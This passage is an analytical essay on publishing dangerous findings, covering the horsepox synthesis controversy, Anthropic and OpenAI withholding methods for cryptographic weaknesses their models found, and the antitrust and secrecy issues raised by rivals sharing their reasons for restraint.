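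He may have been partly right. Most of the scientists who could have made horsepox probably had no funder and little use for it, so their inaction was little evidence that they thought it dangerous. A few may have held back silently for better reasons. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) mentions stories of researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and never published it. Evans could have learned from decisions like these only if he had heard the stories.

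Endy disagreed that the paper added little, but he didn't want to say which parts were new because that would draw attention to them. This weakened his position, since the defenders of publication could list their reasons in full while he had to ask people to trust him.

According to a WHO official, Evans also told the smallpox committee that he did the experiment to show that re-creating a poxvirus was a real possibility. But he had already shown this by announcing the result in 2016, and Defense One was discussing it the following summer, so publishing the method needed some further justification. Tonix's chief executive, Seth Lederman, gave NPR a commercial one, saying that without publication the company could not really communicate with investors and partners. An approved vaccine could also earn Tonix a government voucher that it might sell for hundreds of millions of dollars.

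Commercial considerations had also influenced the decision to make the virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a natural sample and would have supplied it for research, but Evans worried that forgotten restrictions on the sample might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. He said he would not gain personally from sales, though he was a consultant for the company.

The horsepox case fits only part of the unilateralist's curse. As in the model, one team and one journal were enough to decide for everyone, but a company with a financial interest was also pushing towards publication. A private gain lowers the threshold for release even for someone who correctly accounts for other people's restraint, as in the earlier calculation. It is also unclear whether publication was a mistake. Nobody is publicly known to have used the paper to make smallpox, but a few years without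 a known case are weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that was always thought unlikely.

In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had made another relative of smallpox. *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020) says that no one seemed to take note. A scientist might take this silence to mean that the experts had stopped worrying, but the experts may equally have thought that the second virus added little once the first method was public, or that complaining had achieved nothing.

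### Two laboratories find weaknesses separately

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US federal bodies disclosed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later the companies identified themselves in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

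They named no algorithm. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They also said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses. Both companies rescheduled their own switch to those standards for the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

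Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed when each learned of the other's finding, so outsiders can work out what the companies should have inferred but not what they did infer. Each could at least be more confident that its own result was real and see that the other shared its concern. If both went to the government before they knew about each other, they had independently judged the findings too dangerous to publish in the usual way. Their later decision to withhold the methods does not show two independent judgments in the same way, because they had consulted the same officials and announced it together.

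The worrying inference is that somebody else might find the same thing. Suppose a laboratory thinks its discovery is equally likely to be hard, so that any other capable laboratory has a 5% chance of making it within a year, or easy, so that the chance is 50%. It then learns that one competitor has made it. The chance that the discovery is easy rises from 50% to 91%:

P(easy | competitor found it) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91

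With three other capable laboratories, the chance that at least one of them makes the discovery within a year rises from 51% to 81%. The change is probably smaller for a real laboratory, because Anthropic and OpenAI train their models in similar ways and a laboratory that works differently might not find the same weakness. Still, the companies seem to have reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

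Gokaslan and Cohen had expected others to build a model like GPT-2 soon, and took this as a reason to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI treated the prospect of rediscovery as a reason to warn defenders quickly, but still withheld the method. The difference makes sense if a few months matter, because organisations can start replacing vulnerable cryptography as soon as they know they should, without knowing how the attack works.

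The risk of publishing also depends on who is likely to rediscover the method. Lewis and colleagues argue that an easily rediscovered danger is safer to publish when the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, who probably know about it already or soon will. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery, and publishing it gives them a capability they would otherwise lack. Foreign intelligence agencies may find the cryptographic weaknesses whatever Anthropic and OpenAI do, but ordinary criminals are less likely to.

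The announcement still revealed to anyone with a strong model that there is something to find. Announcing GPT-2 had the same drawback. The companies had little choice, because they could hardly ask everyone on the internet to act quickly without giving a reason.

### Why Anthropic published its attack on HAWK

Four months earlier Anthropic had made the opposite decision about a similar kind of finding. On 28 July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, it published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack while working with one researcher. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the attack effectively halved the strength of its keys. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day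 after Anthropic published the attack.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, so an attacker who read Anthropic's paper had nothing to attack. The people choosing the standard learned from the paper that they should not adopt HAWK. But the weaknesses the companies announced in December are in systems that protect the internet now, so publishing the methods would help attackers immediately.

If Anthropic had never published attacks on cryptography, its silence in December would have been routine, and a competitor could have learned very little from it. But it had published one when that was safe, so its refusal to publish the others is much better evidence that it considered them dangerous.

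Anthropic also disclosed in July that the HAWK attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run. In December both companies kept their exact timelines secret. They didn't explain why, but figures like these would help a competitor or an enemy judge how much effort repeating the work would take.

### What a shared reason adds

When a competitor holds back, a developer learns at most that the competitor's estimate fell short of its threshold. In the earlier model, a developer whose own estimate is +1 would still go ahead, but only barely, after learning that one competitor's estimate was negative. The competitor could instead disclose its estimate.

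| What the developer learns about its competitor | Expected value of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.50 | Release |
| Its estimate was negative | +0.06 | Release |
| Its estimate was −0.2 | +0.27 | Release |
| Its estimate was −2 | −0.33 | Hold back |

The developer that has to guess makes a mistake in exactly the case where the warning matters most.

The reasons behind an estimate are more useful still, because the developer can check them. It may find that the competitor relied on the same flawed test, or held back because of a fault that the developer's model doesn't have. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated abuse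 tests. OpenAI could not have learned which of its models were more vulnerable from what Anthropic released or held back.

The companies could also compare their cryptographic findings to estimate how many weaknesses remain for others to find, which neither could do alone. They have not disclosed how many weaknesses they found, or whether they found the same ones. Suppose each found four. If two of them are the same, each company seems to have found about half of the weaknesses, so there are about eight in total. Together the companies know of six, which leaves about two for someone else to find. If only one is the same, each seems to have found about a quarter, so there are about 16 in total and about nine are still unknown. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many were caught both times. The true number of weaknesses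 could be higher than these estimates, since similar models probably search in similar places.

### Secrecy and rivalry

Sharing reasons has its own dangers, which is why Endy would not go into details about horsepox. Each additional person who knows a secret could leak it or have it stolen from them.

Rivalry discourages sharing as early as the planning stage. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) observed that most scientists quite rationally hide their plans to keep others from publishing the result first, and therefore lose their colleagues' advice. Had other experts known about the horsepox plan, they might have suggested developing the technique with a less worrying virus, or publishing the vaccine results without mentioning where the virus came from. Esvelt proposed that for some kinds of research, experts with no conflict of interest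 should review plans confidentially before the experiments begin.

An AI developer has even more to lose by explaining itself to a competitor, since the explanation may reveal what its unreleased models can do. Telling a government first avoids some of this risk. Officials who had heard from both Anthropic and OpenAI could have seen that the two findings were related without either company approaching the other. It is not publicly known whether they did.

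### Competition law

US competition law can also make companies wary of talking to each other. It forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, but a company is generally free to decide on its own to copy a rival. A laboratory that sees a competitor hold back and draws its own conclusion has made no agreement. If the two compare evidence in private and then both delay their products, it is much harder to tell whether they have made one.

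Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

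In July Amodei signed a letter, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and senior figures at Google DeepMind and Meta, asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the letter as companies. But backing the letter falls well short of agreeing to slow down now.

The lawsuit could do harm even if it fails. A competitor's restraint is most useful when the competitor explains it, but the subscribers are treating public explanations as evidence of a conspiracy. A cautious company lawyer might respond by advising executives to say less, and rivals would then have to go back to guessing why a competitor held back.

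Companies' past actions lend some support to Altman's position. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and coordinated their announcement in December 2026. Both cases involved exchanging or publishing evidence about danger, which is probably easier to defend in court than an agreement about when to release a product. Amodei's request makes more sense for talks about holding back commercial models, where customers could plausibly claim a loss.

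In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let companies learn from each other's restraint. They mainly need to know that they can tell each other what their tests found, and each can then decide for itself about release.

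### Withholding that also protects the companies

The subscribers' suspicion has some basis. Bostrom and his co-authors had already warned that deferring to one another could help a cartel, and a company can sincerely believe that a finding is dangerous and still benefit from being one of the few that have it. The Rupture Brief complained in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails was becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult.

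Leading AI companies do cooperate in ways that help their business. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that they were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that extract results from American models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described advocates' fears that treating such copying as theft could restrict open-weight models in general, including those developed independently.

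Secrecy can also delay the discovery of a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues explain that this severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. A later commentary argued that it is unethical to "impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives".

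The best answer to these worries is to withhold as little as possible and let someone who doesn't profit from the secrecy check what is withheld. The cryptography decision does fairly well by this standard. The companies withheld their methods but told everyone what to switch to, and the replacement standards are public. Withholding the methods doesn't stop competitors from selling anything. The companies are also replacing their own systems years earlier than planned, which would be expensive to do for a false alarm.

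Governments have checked at least part of the claim. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Security agencies aren't entirely neutral judges, because they sometimes want to exploit weaknesses themselves. But the NSA was publicly urging people to abandon the vulnerable systems, which it wouldn't do if it wanted to keep using the flaws.

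The companies' plans for their models are harder to assess. Both are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That is sensible protection against criminals, but it could also prevent independent cryptographers from using the best tools to look for the remaining weaknesses, while researchers inside the two companies keep using them. Giving vetted cryptographers access, as Anthropic did for software security with Claude Mythos Preview, would reduce the companies' advantage. A commitment to publish the methods once most of the vulnerable systems are gone would also reduce it, but the companies' statement includes no date for publishing them.
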